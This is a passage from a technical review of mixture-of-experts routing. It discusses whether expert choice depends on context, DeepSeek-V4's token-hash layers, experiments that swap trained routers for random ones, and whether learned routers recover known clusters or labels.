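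Other work they cite also suggests that routing changes with depth. Zheng and colleagues found that multilingual models used different experts for different languages in the shallow and deep layers, but shared experts across languages in the middle layers. Nuriyev and Kulp reconstructed the input tokens from the expert choices alone with 91.2% accuracy. A route therefore usually identifies its token, but the token doesn't necessarily determine its route. There are about 4 × 10¹⁴ ways to pick eight experts out of 256, so even a single layer's choice can identify the token and still vary with context.

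### Does this explain why hashing works?

In the earlier experiments, the fixed tables of Roller and colleagues and of *StableMoE* worked better deeper in the network than at its start. Learned routers resemble tables most in the early layers, so this suggests that hashing doesn't work only because of that resemblance.

These models had only one or a few expert layers and activated one expert per token, so they are only loosely comparable to Qwen3.5. Still, the comparison suggests that a lookup table can work well even where a trained router would use context. The expert still receives that context through the hidden state. Roller and colleagues improved a Switch model by making its router depend on the token alone.

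The overlap measurements also cannot show how much context-dependent routing improves prediction. If a router changes three of a token's eight experts from one passage to another, the new experts may predict the next token much better, or they may function almost identically to the old ones. Measuring the improvement requires comparing losses.

### Holding the token fixed

Another way to test whether routing depends on context is to hold the token fixed and check whether the chosen experts still indicate which text it came from. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, using Qwen3 and gpt-oss models that solved the same problems many times. They picked markers that recur in every solution and recorded which experts the model used to produce them and with what weights.

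They compared these records by a weighted Jaccard overlap, which divides the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones:

WJ(u, v) = Σ min(uₑ, vₑ) / Σ max(uₑ, vₑ)

For example, suppose one token uses expert 1 with weight 0.9 and expert 2 with weight 0.1, and another uses expert 1 with weight 0.9 and expert 3 with weight 0.1. The ordinary overlap is 1/3, but the weighted overlap is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, because the expert they share has most of the weight for both tokens.

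In the first test, the marker was the token that ends a Qwen model's answer, and the model was solving ten competition mathematics problems. When Chen and colleagues looked up the solutions with the most similar routing, fewer than 5% belonged to a different problem. The figure would be about 90% if routing were unrelated to the problem and each problem had equally many solutions. The second test used the marker that opens gpt-oss's final response and compared low, medium and high reasoning effort. Fewer than 1% of the matches came from a different effort setting, compared with about 67% expected by chance.

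These tests fix the token that the model produces, but a lookup table would choose experts by the token that the model reads. When the model produces the end marker, its experts process the hidden state of the token before it. If solutions to one problem end in a full stop and solutions to another in a bracket, a table could route them differently without using context. It probably could not separate ten problems this way, since many solutions are likely to end in the same few characters. The test of reasoning effort is less open to this objection because its marker has three tokens. When the model produces the second and third, the token it reads is an earlier part of the same marker.

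Chen and colleagues also compared solutions to a single problem, and checked whether those with similar routing reached the same final answer. Their score corrects for chance:

A = (p − b) / (1 − b)

Here p is the share of nearest neighbours with the same answer, and b is the share expected by chance. If b is 0.5 and 80% of the neighbours agree, the score is 0.6. Routing at the marker that opens the answer already carried some information about the answer to come. Widening the window to 16 tokens by adding those just after the marker raised the score to 0.86 on a set of science questions and to between 0.54 and 0.59 on two sets of mathematics problems. The result for the marker alone is better evidence that routing depends on context, because the longer window includes the beginning of the answer. Two solutions that open with the same answer contain the same tokens there, and even a pure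 lookup table would route those tokens alike.

### The same tokens in different subjects

Routing can differ between subjects just because subjects use different words. A lookup table that sent "insulin" to one expert and "integer" to another would seem to have a medical expert and a programming expert. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reduced this effect by comparing subjects only on tokens that occurred in all of them.

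They studied the individual neurons, or hidden units, inside the experts of six models. Their texts formed nine groups, which covered chat, code, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, partly as ordinary text and partly as multiple-choice questions. For each group, they scored every neuron by

I = ‖w‖ √(Σ (p a)²)

where a is the neuron's activation on a token, p is the weight that the router gives to the neuron's expert, and w is the vector that the neuron contributes to the expert's output. The sum runs over all the tokens in the group, and p is zero when the router does not select the expert. A neuron therefore scores highly if it makes large contributions to the model's computation on that kind of text.

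Zhou and colleagues then took the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two samples from the same group shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model. Samples from different groups shared 15 to 24%, compared with 6.25% for random sets.

To see how much of this difference came from vocabulary, they repeated the calculation using only the token types that appeared in both samples of all nine groups. This left 6 to 11 types, depending on the model, covering 8.7 to 16.3% of the text. In OLMoE, the overlap between different groups rose from 23.7 to 48.2%, so token identity accounted for part of the original difference. But the overlap within a group also rose, from 74.3 to 85.7%. The gap shrank from 50.7 to 37.4 percentage points, leaving it at 74% of its original size. The other five models kept between 82 and 91% of the gap.

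The same tokens thus rely on different neurons in different subjects. But the evidence comes from very few token types, which had to occur in English, Chinese and code and so were presumably mostly punctuation and other very common tokens. These have little meaning of their own, and context may affect them more than it affects a word such as "insulin".

The measure also combines the router's choice of experts with which neurons activate inside them. Even under a pure token hash, a comma would go to the same expert in a medical text and in a program, but its hidden state would differ, so it could activate different neurons there. A gap on shared tokens is therefore possible even if the router ignores context.

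To get some idea of the router's role, Zhou and colleagues also calculated how many top neurons two subjects could share if every expert ranked its neurons in the same order for both. The subjects could then differ only in how many top neurons came from each expert. If one subject's top ten neurons include eight from expert 1 and two from expert 2, and another's include three and seven, the subjects can share at most three from expert 1 and two from expert 2, or half of the ten.

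In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this upper limit averaged 28.9%, while the actual overlap between subjects was 16.3%, so subjects must use different neurons even within the experts they share. The limit is far below the 66.1% overlap between samples of the same subject, which suggests that subjects also use different experts. However, the calculation used all tokens, so differences in vocabulary could explain much of this second gap. It does not show how much the router responds to context when the token stays the same.

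### A fixed table in DeepSeek-V4's first layers

DeepSeek-AI built a lookup table into the early layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a very large model whose weights came out in April 2026 (Willison, 2026). The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, specifies token hashing for the first three expert layers of both the Pro model and the smaller Flash model, and learned routers for the rest.

The table gives each vocabulary item six experts in each hash layer, but the layer still uses router scores to decide how much each expert contributes. The documentation of FlashInfer, a software library for running language models, gives the formula. If zᵢ is the score of a selected expert, its weight is

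wᵢ = √softplus(zᵢ) / Σⱼ √softplus(zⱼ), with softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ),

where the sum runs over the experts in the token's row of the table. With two experts and scores of 2 and 0, the weights would be about 0.64 and 0.36. Context can change these weights through the hidden state, but it cannot bring in an expert that the table leaves out. The same token therefore always has a Jaccard overlap of 1 in these layers. In its use of learned weights, the design resembles *StableMoE* more than the original hash layer.

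DeepSeek-AI describes the table as a predefined hash function of the token's ID but doesn't give the function. NVIDIA's guide to running *DeepSeek-V4* lists three integer routing tables in the released model, one for each hash layer. A software patch on GitCode treats the table as a parameter that training cannot change. When no released table is available, the patch assigns experts in rotation as a placeholder, which is unsuitable for real training according to the patch's description. A stored table could come from a random draw, a balanced assignment based on token frequencies or some other rule.

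The technical report does not compare the hash layers with learned routing in the same layers, and it gives no reason for using them where it introduces them. Its conclusion mentions that, to reduce risk, DeepSeek-AI kept many components that had passed preliminary tests. These may include the hash layers, but the conclusion does not name them.

One plausible reason is that learned routers tend to collapse in early layers. The AI chip company Cerebras found that routers balanced their loads well in the middle of a network but sent most tokens to one or two experts in the early and late layers. A fixed table cannot collapse in this way, although common tokens still make its loads uneven.

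Training stability could be another reason for using hash layers. DeepSeek-AI traced sudden jumps in the loss to extreme values in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse. When the loss jumped, the training system went back a short way and chose experts using an older copy of the model's parameters, while the current parameters did the rest of the computation. This weakened the feedback between the router and the rest of the network. A fixed table removes that feedback from the choice of experts, but DeepSeek-AI does not present this as the reason for its hash layers.

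The placement of the hash layers fits the evidence from Qwen3.5 that early routing depends most on token identity. But these layers replaced DeepSeek-V3's initial dense layers, which had no router, so the change does not show that a table matches a learned router there. The use of learned routers in the later layers also does not show that tables would fail in them. Testing either point would require training models that differ only in which kind of router those layers use.

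## Replacing a trained router with random choices

Researchers can test how much a router's choices matter for prediction by replacing one or more of a trained model's routers with random choices and measuring how much worse the model predicts.

Replacing a trained router with random choices differs from training a model with random routing, because the experts have already adapted to the learned router's assignments. Random choices then send them kinds of tokens they rarely saw in training. The damage measures how interchangeable the experts have become, not how much the model gained from learning to route. Reshuffling a token hash model's table after training would probably also do a lot of damage, even though its routing was never learned. Large damage therefore shows that experts depend on consistent assignments, but not that the assignments had to be learned.

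### Why random choices in one layer may do little harm

Random routing can do little damage even when the experts differ. An MoE layer adds its output y to the hidden state h, so the next layer receives h + y. With randomly chosen experts, the output is r and the next layer receives h + r. If y and r are each a tenth as long as h, and all three vectors are perpendicular, the angle between h + y and h + r is only about 8°, even though y and r have nothing in common. The residual connection, which carries h past the experts unchanged, preserves most of the information.

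Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router, so randomizing the router does not remove their contribution. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, runs two shared experts alongside six of its 64 routed experts for each token.

Later layers can also repair some of the damage, since they may add information that the disturbed layer failed to provide. The last layer has no experts after it to do this. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed the highest-weighted active experts from single layers of OLMoE, an open model with 16 layers and eight active experts per token. In the five layers they tested between layer 0 and layer 9, removing seven of the eight raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average (under 9% in perplexity). In the last layer, removing two raised the loss by 0.155 (17% in perplexity), and removing seven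 raised it by 0.431 (54%).

The lack of later layers may not be the only reason the damage was concentrated at the end. Removing one expert also moved the hidden state about 41 times as far in the last layer as in the first. But a Qwen model showed a similar increase without the same concentration of damage, so the larger shift can't fully explain it either.

### An early test on images

Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*, randomized the routers of a trained image classifier. The model treats patches of each image as tokens, and each MoE layer sends a patch to two experts. The researchers replaced one router at a time with random scores that made every pair of experts equally likely, then measured how often the model's top label was correct.

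Random routing hurt the model most in the last two MoE layers, 21 and 23, and more in layer 21 than in layer 23. The model tolerated it in most of the intermediate layers, but not in layer 9. In a larger model of the same family, experts in the last few layers tended to receive patches from particular classes of image, while in the first few layers the choice of expert followed the patch's position in the image.

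Training noise and low router weights may partly explain why early layers tolerate random routing. Noise added to the router scores during training changed about 15% of choices in earlier layers but only 2 to 3% in deeper ones, so early experts were trained on some patches that would normally have gone to other experts. The router also gave low weights to the selected experts in the early layers of the larger model. These models do not rescale the selected weights to sum to one, so experts with low weights contribute little, whichever ones the router picks.

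Riquelme and colleagues used the result to design models that used less compute by placing experts only near the end of the network, and these typically lost little quality. But when they randomized every router from the first MoE layer up to a given layer, performance fell quickly as they included more layers. They concluded that tokens' paths through the trained model were far from random or meaningless, even though most individual routers had seemed dispensable.

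### One layer at a time in language models

In *UniPool*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the single-layer test on three production language models. They replaced the router with uniformly random choices in one MoE layer at a time, covering each MoE layer in the deeper half of the network, and averaged the results. The models answered five sets of multiple-choice questions on science, everyday physical knowledge and common sense, without examples in the prompt.

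| Model | Accuracy, learned router | Accuracy, one random layer | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 67.92% | 66.29% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 54.19% | 53.03% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.02% | 72.06% | 1.0 |

Accuracy fell on every test for every model, by 0.4 to 2.5 points. Guessing would score about 35% on average, because some of the tests offer two options and others usually four. Routing randomly in one layer removed about 2.5% of Qwen3's above-chance accuracy, 5% of Qwen1.5-MoE's and 6% of DeepSeek's.

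Eight experts drawn at random from Qwen3's 128 include an average of only 0.5 of the eight the router would have chosen, so random choice replaces nearly all of the routed experts. Huang and colleagues infer that the router's learned choice adds little over a random one in deep layers because the experts there are only weakly differentiated.

The residual connection and later layers could also keep the drop small. Shared experts cannot be the reason in Qwen3, which has none and had the smallest drop. Some layers may also matter much more than the average indicates. Qwen3 has 24 layers in its deeper half, so the average drop would be about one point if one layer caused a 12-point drop and each of the others a half-point drop. Such unevenness is quite possible, given what happened in the last layers of OLMoE and the image classifier.

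Huang and colleagues also tested models they had trained, each with eight experts per layer and one active per token. In an ordinary MoE model with 469 million active parameters, routing randomly in one layer lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points, from 45.10% to 43.83%. They compared this model with one trained by their own method, UniPool, which lets layers share a pool of experts for the first 2,000 of 60,000 training steps and then permanently assigns each expert to one layer. The UniPool model started with higher accuracy but lost 3.3 points, from 47.05% to 43.77%, so a single random layer removed its whole advantage on average.

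The two models have the same number of experts per layer, so how interchangeable the experts become seems to depend on how they are trained. But each result comes from one training run, and the models also use different formulas for their router scores. Because the test rescales the weight of the randomly chosen expert, Huang and colleagues call it a sensitivity test, not a causal one.

### Whether the experts are interchangeable

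*HDA-MoE* (2026) replaces one selected expert with one that narrowly missed selection and measures the cosine similarity between the layer's outputs before and after the swap. Across four models, the similarity averaged 0.949 when the replaced expert was not the router's first choice. Replacing the first choice changed the output more.

An average similarity of 0.949 is weak evidence that experts are interchangeable, because most of the selected experts stay in place. If eight experts contributed perpendicular vectors of equal length, replacing one with another perpendicular vector would still give a similarity of 7/8, or 0.875. If the old and new experts both had half the weight of the other seven, the similarity would be about 0.97. The measured average falls between these two values, so it is compatible with experts whose outputs are perpendicular.

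*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2026) compared the kinds of hidden state that experts receive. For each expert, it found the 128 directions that best described the expert's inputs. These directions overlapped substantially between experts in all six models studied, but the directions of the experts chosen for a token still described its hidden state better than those of alternative sets of experts with similar loads. This held in all 18 layers tested, and the median share of the hidden state left unexplained was 28% higher for the alternatives. This shows that routing is selective, but a frozen random router would probably pass the same test, because it also sends similar hidden states to the same expert.

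Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) give evidence in *What MoE Routing Controls* that the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B do different things. In each of 16 middle layers, they found the expert used most often for words about religion, then raised its router score while the model continued neutral prompts. When these experts had about the weight that a first-choice expert normally has, religious words became 3.45 times as likely as usual. Random experts forced in at a range of weights did not raise the probability above its normal level, and random experts chosen to match the religion experts in output size or frequency of use did not reproduce the effect.

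Which experts the router picks therefore matters, even in the same model that lost only a point when one layer was routed at random. But the effect on religious words was small in absolute terms, and steering towards concepts hardly changed the model's text. Only two of the nine concepts tested, religion and money, responded strongly.

How often the router selects experts is also a poor guide to how much they matter. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) grouped experts into families by the text they received and recorded a prediction of each family's role. They then compared the damage from switching off whole families with the damage from switching off the same number of random experts. The amount of routing a family received did not predict how important it was or whether the damage stayed within its supposed subject. The experts in heaviest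 general use were redundant.

### Better routes for the same token

Average accuracy combines tokens that almost any expert could handle with tokens for which the choice of expert matters. Yoon and colleagues separated the two by trying many routes for the same token. They used a model's own solutions to mathematics problems, keeping only those with correct answers. At each token position, they changed only which experts one layer used and recorded the probability of the next token in the solution.

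Each comparison used 32 alternative routes with the same number of experts as the learned one. To create them, Yoon and colleagues took the 32 experts with the highest router scores, added random noise to the scores, and selected the top k again. They called a position confident if the alternatives gave the next token an average probability above 90%, ambiguous if the average was between 50 and 90%, and fragile if it was 50% or less. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the results were:

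| Measure | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile | If ranks were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positions | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% | |
| Learned route is best of 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| Learned route is in best 5 | 68.8% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 15.2% |
| Learned route is in best 10 | 80.5% | 26.5% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| Next-token probability, learned route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% | |
| Next-token probability, best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% | |

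On confident tokens, the learned route is usually the best one, but the choice makes almost no difference because every route does well. On fragile tokens, the best route raises the probability of the next token by 20 percentage points, and the router almost never selects it. Yoon and colleagues describe the router as uninformative on such tokens.

The 20-point gap overstates the router's error because it compares one route with the best of 33, chosen after seeing the answer. If the routes differed only by normally distributed chance, the best would still be expected to lie about two standard deviations above the average. The average alternative is a fairer comparison, and the learned route's probability stays close to that average at every level of difficulty. This doesn't make the router equivalent to uniform random choice, because the alternatives are drawn from the 32 experts it scores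 highest, with higher-scoring experts more likely to be chosen. The test therefore mainly concerns how the router ranks plausible candidates.

The gap on fragile tokens was smaller in the first and middle layers, at 11 and 13 points. In the last layers of three other models, it ranged from 12 to 25 points. The router was more informative in some models than in others. In OLMoE, the learned route was among the best ten for 59% of fragile tokens, nearly twice the rate expected by chance.

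Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to the training signal. Let wⱼ be the weight of a selected expert, with the weights summing to one, and let ∇L be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output y. The loss then changes with expert j's score at the rate

∂L/∂zⱼ = wⱼ ∇L · (Eⱼ(h) − y)

if the router selected expert j, and at a rate of zero if it did not. Training raises a selected expert's score when moving y towards that expert's output would lower the loss. It makes no such comparison for the other experts. A balance loss can raise their scores, but without any evidence that they would predict the next token better.

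This explains how a better route can go unnoticed, but it applies to easy tokens as well as difficult ones. The failures show up on difficult tokens at least partly because the routes give noticeably different predictions only on those tokens.

To check whether a router could find better routes, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. They sampled several routes for each difficult token and adjusted the router to favour the one with the lowest loss. Two models became slightly more likely to solve competition problems within a given number of attempts. On the original Qwen3 solutions, the new router picked the best route for fragile tokens 1.9% of the time, up from 0.6%, but the average next-token probability in that group did not rise.

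This result matters for specialization because choosing different experts for the same token can substantially change the prediction. The experts are not interchangeable on such tokens, even if the router fails to exploit their differences. A test that averages over all tokens can easily miss this, because the model's predictions are confident for nearly four fifths of them. The differences between experts need not correspond to concepts, since the comparison measures only how well each route predicts one token.

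### Why the losses from single layers do not add up

The drops from randomizing one layer at a time can't be added up to estimate the loss from randomizing all 24 layers in Qwen3's deeper half at once. The sum is 23 points (24 times the average drop of 0.96), but the actual loss could be larger or smaller. If either of two layers can supply a piece of information, randomizing one does no harm but randomizing both loses the information, so the sum is too low. If the model needs both layers working together, randomizing either one does all the damage, and the sum counts it twice.

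Compared with randomizing a single layer, choosing experts at random in several layers makes later layers less able to repair an early error, because their own experts may also be wrong. Those experts also receive hidden states that earlier mistakes have already altered. The image classifier's rapid decline is consistent with this explanation.

In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) found a similar pattern in nine language models. They asked each model whether a step in a solution was correct, while replacing its router scores with scores recorded on another solution. Replacing them in one layer had a weak effect on the judgment. Replacing them in all the MoE layers, for every token of the step, had a larger effect in all nine models and reversed between 6 and 23% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Random changes of the same size reversed 3 to 11%. Du and colleagues note that a weak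 effect in one layer does not rule out a large effect from changing many. But the shift in judgment rarely depended on whether the replacement scores came from a correct or an incorrect step, although in eight of the models the scores could be used to tell the two apart fairly well.

Random routing throughout a network can also do little harm. It hardly affected the trained Switch model in the THOR translation experiments, but that model was barely better than a dense one, so its experts may have differed little in what they had learned.

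## Whether balanced routers find groups that are known to be in the data

Experts can make different predictions without corresponding to concepts a person would recognize. Researchers can't use ordinary text to determine whether experts match such concepts, because nobody knows the correct way to divide the text. They have therefore tested routers on data whose groups are known in advance, either because they generated the data or because every text or image has a label.

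### Well-separated clusters

Dikkala and colleagues, whose full-width language models did about equally well with frozen and learned routers, also built artificial data with known groups. In their simplest test, each input is a point with 24 coordinates from one of 64 well-separated Gaussian clusters (round clouds of points). The correct output is a random vector of ten numbers, the same for every point in a cluster. The router is linear, and each expert ignores its input and returns one learned vector, so the model can solve the task only if the router separates the clusters and every cluster has an expert. Given enough data, the test loss fell almost to zero once there were 64 experts.

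To check the routing itself, they averaged the router's probabilities over all the points in a cluster and calculated the entropy of the result, which is low when a cluster's points go to few experts. The values they report behave like the exponential of the entropy, which can be read as the effective number of experts per cluster. This number is 1 if a single expert gets all the points and 2 if two experts share them equally. It approached 1 as the amount of training data increased.

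A router with very large weights could also score well on this measure, because large weights make the softmax concentrate its probability on a few experts whatever the input. As a control, Dikkala and colleagues shuffled the columns of the trained router's matrix, which keeps the size of the weights but breaks their connection to the input coordinates. The shuffled router spread each cluster over many more experts, so the trained router had learned where the clusters were.

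A frozen router cannot solve this task with experts that ignore their inputs, so they used three-layer experts to compare learned and frozen routing. The learned router again matched clusters to experts and had a much lower test loss than the frozen one. All the models fitted their training data almost perfectly, so the learned router's advantage was in generalizing to new points. The model with the learned router also beat a dense network with similar computation, but did slightly worse than a dense network with as many parameters as all the experts together.

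The router could also largely ignore irrelevant information. When the researchers added 216 coordinates of pure noise to the 24 useful ones, the useful coordinates' share of the router's squared weights rose from 10% to 84% during training. With weight decay, which penalizes large weights, it rose to 90%.

These experiments were easier for the router than training a language model would be. During training, every expert processed every input and the router weighted their outputs, so every expert received a gradient. The model picked a single expert only after training. The router's learning rate was also ten times the experts' rate, because otherwise the experts might have memorized the data before the router learned to divide it.

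A test with real images used CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Each input was a picture and a random vector v, and the target was the product of v and a second vector set by the picture's class. An image network routed inputs to 200 experts. The loss was 0.55 when this network was trained and 0.80 when it was frozen. Routing may not explain the whole difference, because the experts also received features from the image network, and freezing it would have made those features less useful. The losses alone don't show that experts matched classes.

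### Inputs that belong to several groups

In the cluster tests, every input belonged to one group. Dikkala and colleagues also ran two harder tests. In the first, the input was a sequence of points from 32 clusters, and the model routed each point separately but had to predict a single total for the sequence. In the second, each input was the sum of points from two clusters, whose centres they call atoms. This setup comes from dictionary learning, which tries to explain data as combinations of a few basic parts.

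| Test | Loss, learned router | Loss, frozen router | Loss, dense | Effective experts, learned router | Effective experts, shuffled router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences of 4 points | 0.0016 | 0.0046 | 0.0044 | 13.0 | 14.3 |
| Sequences of 8 points | 0.0017 | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 14.1 | 15.4 |
| Sequences of 16 points | 0.0015 | 0.0027 | 0.0015 | 14.3 | 15.6 |
| Sums of two out of 32 atoms | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
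| Sums of two out of 128 atoms | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

All of these models have 32 experts. With sequences of four points, the learned router reduced the loss to about a third of the frozen router's, but it spread each cluster over an effective 13 experts, only slightly fewer than its shuffled copy did. A learned router can therefore achieve a much lower loss than a frozen one without sorting the data into its true groups.

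With sums of 32 atoms, the frozen router did as well as the learned one, and shuffling the learned router did not change how widely it spread its inputs. Dikkala and colleagues concluded that the router's choices had become sharper because its weights grew large, not because it had found the atoms. The router had learned a little about the atoms, since it used an effective 8.1 experts over all pairs but 6.4 when one of the two atoms stayed the same. The dense model that scored 0.19 had a single layer. A two-layer dense network scored 0.043 in a comparison where the MoE model scored 0.041, so experts barely helped there.

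The frozen router probably did well because the experts were linear functions and the task mainly required different linear functions in different regions of the input space, so a random division into regions was good enough. With 128 atoms, a random division was no longer good enough, and training the router lowered the loss from 0.38 to 0.23. Even then, the learned router was no more selective than its shuffled copy.

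Language resembles the sums more than the separate clusters. In one sentence, "bank" can be a noun, singular, about money and at the end of a clause, and its hidden state has to represent all of this. No division into experts can group tokens by every property. With 32 atoms there are 496 pairs, and each atom occurs in 31 of them. If every atom had its own expert and every input went to only one expert, each pair would have to go to the expert for one of its two atoms, so an expert would receive on average only half of the inputs that contain its atom. Activating two experts per token would solve the problem for pairs, but a word in a text has far more than two properties.

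### What the recovery proofs assume

Several papers prove that a trained router can find hidden clusters. *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) studies a task with two possible answers, plus and minus. Each input consists of patches, one of which contains a vector that marks the input's cluster. Another contains the cluster's label vector, whose sign gives the correct answer. A third contains another cluster's label vector with a random sign, as a distraction, and the remaining patches are noise.

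A single network that adds up separate contributions from the patches can't get more than 87.5% of these inputs right if the distraction is as strong as the true signal. The reason is visible in four inputs from two clusters, with label vectors v₁ and v₂:

| Cluster mark | True label patch | Distracting patch | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +v₁ | −v₂ | Plus |
| 2 | −v₂ | +v₁ | Minus |
| 1 | −v₁ | +v₂ | Minus |
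| 2 | +v₂ | −v₁ | Plus |

The inputs in the top two rows contain the same label vectors with the same signs and differ only in the cluster mark. The network gets both right only if mark 1 contributes more towards "plus" than mark 2. The bottom two rows require the opposite, so the network gets at least one of the four wrong. The distracting sign disagrees with the true one in half of all inputs, so the error is at least 1/4 × 1/2, or 12.5%.

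An MoE model can avoid this conflict by using the mark to route each input to an expert that detects only that cluster's label vector. Chen and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds such a solution, with nearly 100% accuracy, and that the random initial weights determine which expert gets which cluster. The experts must be nonlinear. A mixture of linear experts could represent the correct solution, but in the paper's experiments training did not find it, and the router did not recover the clusters.

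The proof makes strong assumptions. All clusters are equally common, every input carries exactly one mark, and the marks and label vectors are all perpendicular to one another. The router starts at zero, and random noise in its scores spreads the inputs over the experts early in training. The loss contains no balance term.

Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, extend such results to predicting a number. In their data, each cluster has its own function, and all clusters share another function, whose multipliers differ between clusters and add up to zero. With two clusters, for example, the shared function might be added in one and subtracted in the other. They prove that a single network trained on all the data fails because it receives conflicting gradients. An expert trained on only one cluster does not have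 this problem.

Here too the clusters are equally common, and their number stays fixed as the input dimension grows. The directions that identify the clusters are perpendicular to those that matter for the predictions. The experts and the router train in separate phases. The experts train first, the router then takes a single gradient step, and finally the experts train again from random weights. In the later phases, the router activates every expert that scores at least zero, and this rule replaces a balance loss. Language models instead train their routers and experts together, usually with a fixed number of active experts.

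Dikkala and colleagues prove a recovery result for equal-sized Gaussian clusters. For k clusters, the result requires a number of experts proportional to k log k, and each row of the router's matrix must start as a randomly chosen training example. With that many rows, every cluster very probably supplies at least one, so the router already has a row pointing towards each cluster before training begins. The proof mainly shows that the experts then adapt to the clusters while the router keeps its directions.

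When clusters are equal in size, a router can keep loads even and still find the correct groups. The proofs therefore show that gradient descent can find groups under favourable conditions, but they don't cover how a balance loss affects groups of unequal size.

Training can also fail to produce specialized experts when the input labels the groups. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) generated data from a set of rules and trained models with as many modules (their word for experts) as rules. In one task, each rule was a different weighted sum of two inputs. The model also received a label for the rule, so the router needed only that label to distinguish the rules. The trained models still specialized poorly. In one example, a module was never active while another handled two rules. Discrete selection can't be the cause, because all modules processed every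 input and the model weighted their outputs. Assigning one module to each rule by hand improved results substantially when there were many rules, but not much when there were few.

### Routing by known labels

Some real datasets have labels that look like natural groups, such as language. Fan and colleagues trained a model with four experts per layer on Wikipedia articles in English, German, French and Italian, sending each sequence to the expert for its language. This model had a perplexity of 11.716, compared with 11.605 for a learned router that chose experts once per sequence, in the first block, and kept that choice in all later layers. The researchers were surprised that separating the languages did not do better.

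The comparison may be unfair to language routing. The learned router's score comes from a model with two active experts, while the description of language routing suggests that it ran only the one expert for each language. With one active expert, the learned router scored a worse 13.632, so language routing would have beaten it by almost two points with equal computation. Language routing was also slightly better than a dense model with the feed-forward width of one expert, which scored 11.815. But it was still well behind the dense model of double width, which scored 10.831, so it was not a good use of four experts whether it ran one of them or more.

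Fan and colleagues also checked whether learned routers had separated text by language. In a model that routed whole sequences separately in each layer, all four languages went to the experts in about the same proportions. When the model routed single tokens, the languages used the experts unevenly. The researchers thought this probably came from differences in how the tokenizer splits each language. Even a fixed table assigning tokens to experts would reproduce those differences.

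Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel (2023), in *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing*, added small experts to pretrained networks and compared learned routers with routing by known labels. They fine-tuned a language model on eight datasets of language tasks and an image classifier on pictures in six styles, such as paintings and sketches. Each layer sent the whole input to one expert. On the pictures, every router that learned to pick a single expert did worse than routing by style. On the language tasks, the best of these routers, which was trained by reinforcement learning, did better than routing by dataset.

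Most of the learned routers for the pictures sent nearly everything to one expert, but sent quick line drawings to a separate one. Balancing was difficult for the language datasets, which differed in size by up to a factor of about a thousand, and Muqeeth and colleagues left out the balance loss because it tended to lower accuracy.

The paper's own method uses the router's probabilities to average the weights of all the experts into one, which gives the router an exact gradient. It beat routing by label by 2.7 percentage points on the language tasks and 0.6 on the pictures. One of its routers used the same experts for three tasks that all compare pairs of sentences. The given labels were therefore not the best groups for prediction, and a router with a better training signal could improve on them. Assigning each example to a fixed random expert did badly, with 66.9% accuracy on the language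 tasks and 52.4% on the pictures. Whole examples, unlike tokens, rarely recur, so this rule gives an expert nothing consistent to learn.

In *SpecDrop*, Wang and Lei (2026) used known categories to weight parallel sub-networks, which they call branches. Every branch processes every input, but the branch assigned to the input's category gets a larger weight. On CIFAR-100 they used 20 broad categories and 20 branches, with a weight of 0.7 for the assigned branch and 0.3 for each of the others. The weights add up to 6.4, so the assigned branch supplies about 11% of the mixture and each of the others about 5%.

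| Data | Known categories | Weighted by category | Same branches, equal weights | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 20 | 79.23% | 63.08% | 74.48% |
| ImageNet (accuracy) | 46 | 79.89% | 73.36% | 76.38% |
| SlimPajama text (perplexity) | 7 | 45.38 | 45.28 | 44.80 |

The large gains on images come partly from the category label, which the model also receives at test time and which rules out most wrong answers. When Wang and Lei used the same label to exclude classes outside the category from the dense models' predictions, accuracy rose to 85.23% on CIFAR-100 and 83.65% on ImageNet, higher than with routing.

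The result on text is more informative about specialization. The seven categories are the sources of the documents. Wang and Lei switched off each branch in turn and checked which source was affected most. For 94.4% of the sources, removing the branch assigned to that source did the most damage, compared with 5.6% with equal weights. The branches had clearly specialized in known groups, but perplexity was no better.

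Wang and Lei attribute this to the mixed content of the sources. By their measure, 56.1% of 512-token passages covered more than one topic. However, how mixed a passage was did not predict whether routing helped on it (correlation −0.001). They suggest that the mixing matters during training as a whole rather than passage by passage, but their experiments don't test this.

Strictly separating the known groups gave worse results. A text model with a separate expert for each source scored 53.31, compared with 52.05 for a token hash and 49.54 for Switch (lower is better). On CIFAR-100, sending each picture only to its category's branch lowered accuracy to 57.67%, below the result of weighting all branches equally. Each branch learned from only a twentieth of the data and could share nothing with the others. Adding a branch that processed every picture raised the accuracy of strict routing to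 76.95%.

### Even loads and uneven concepts

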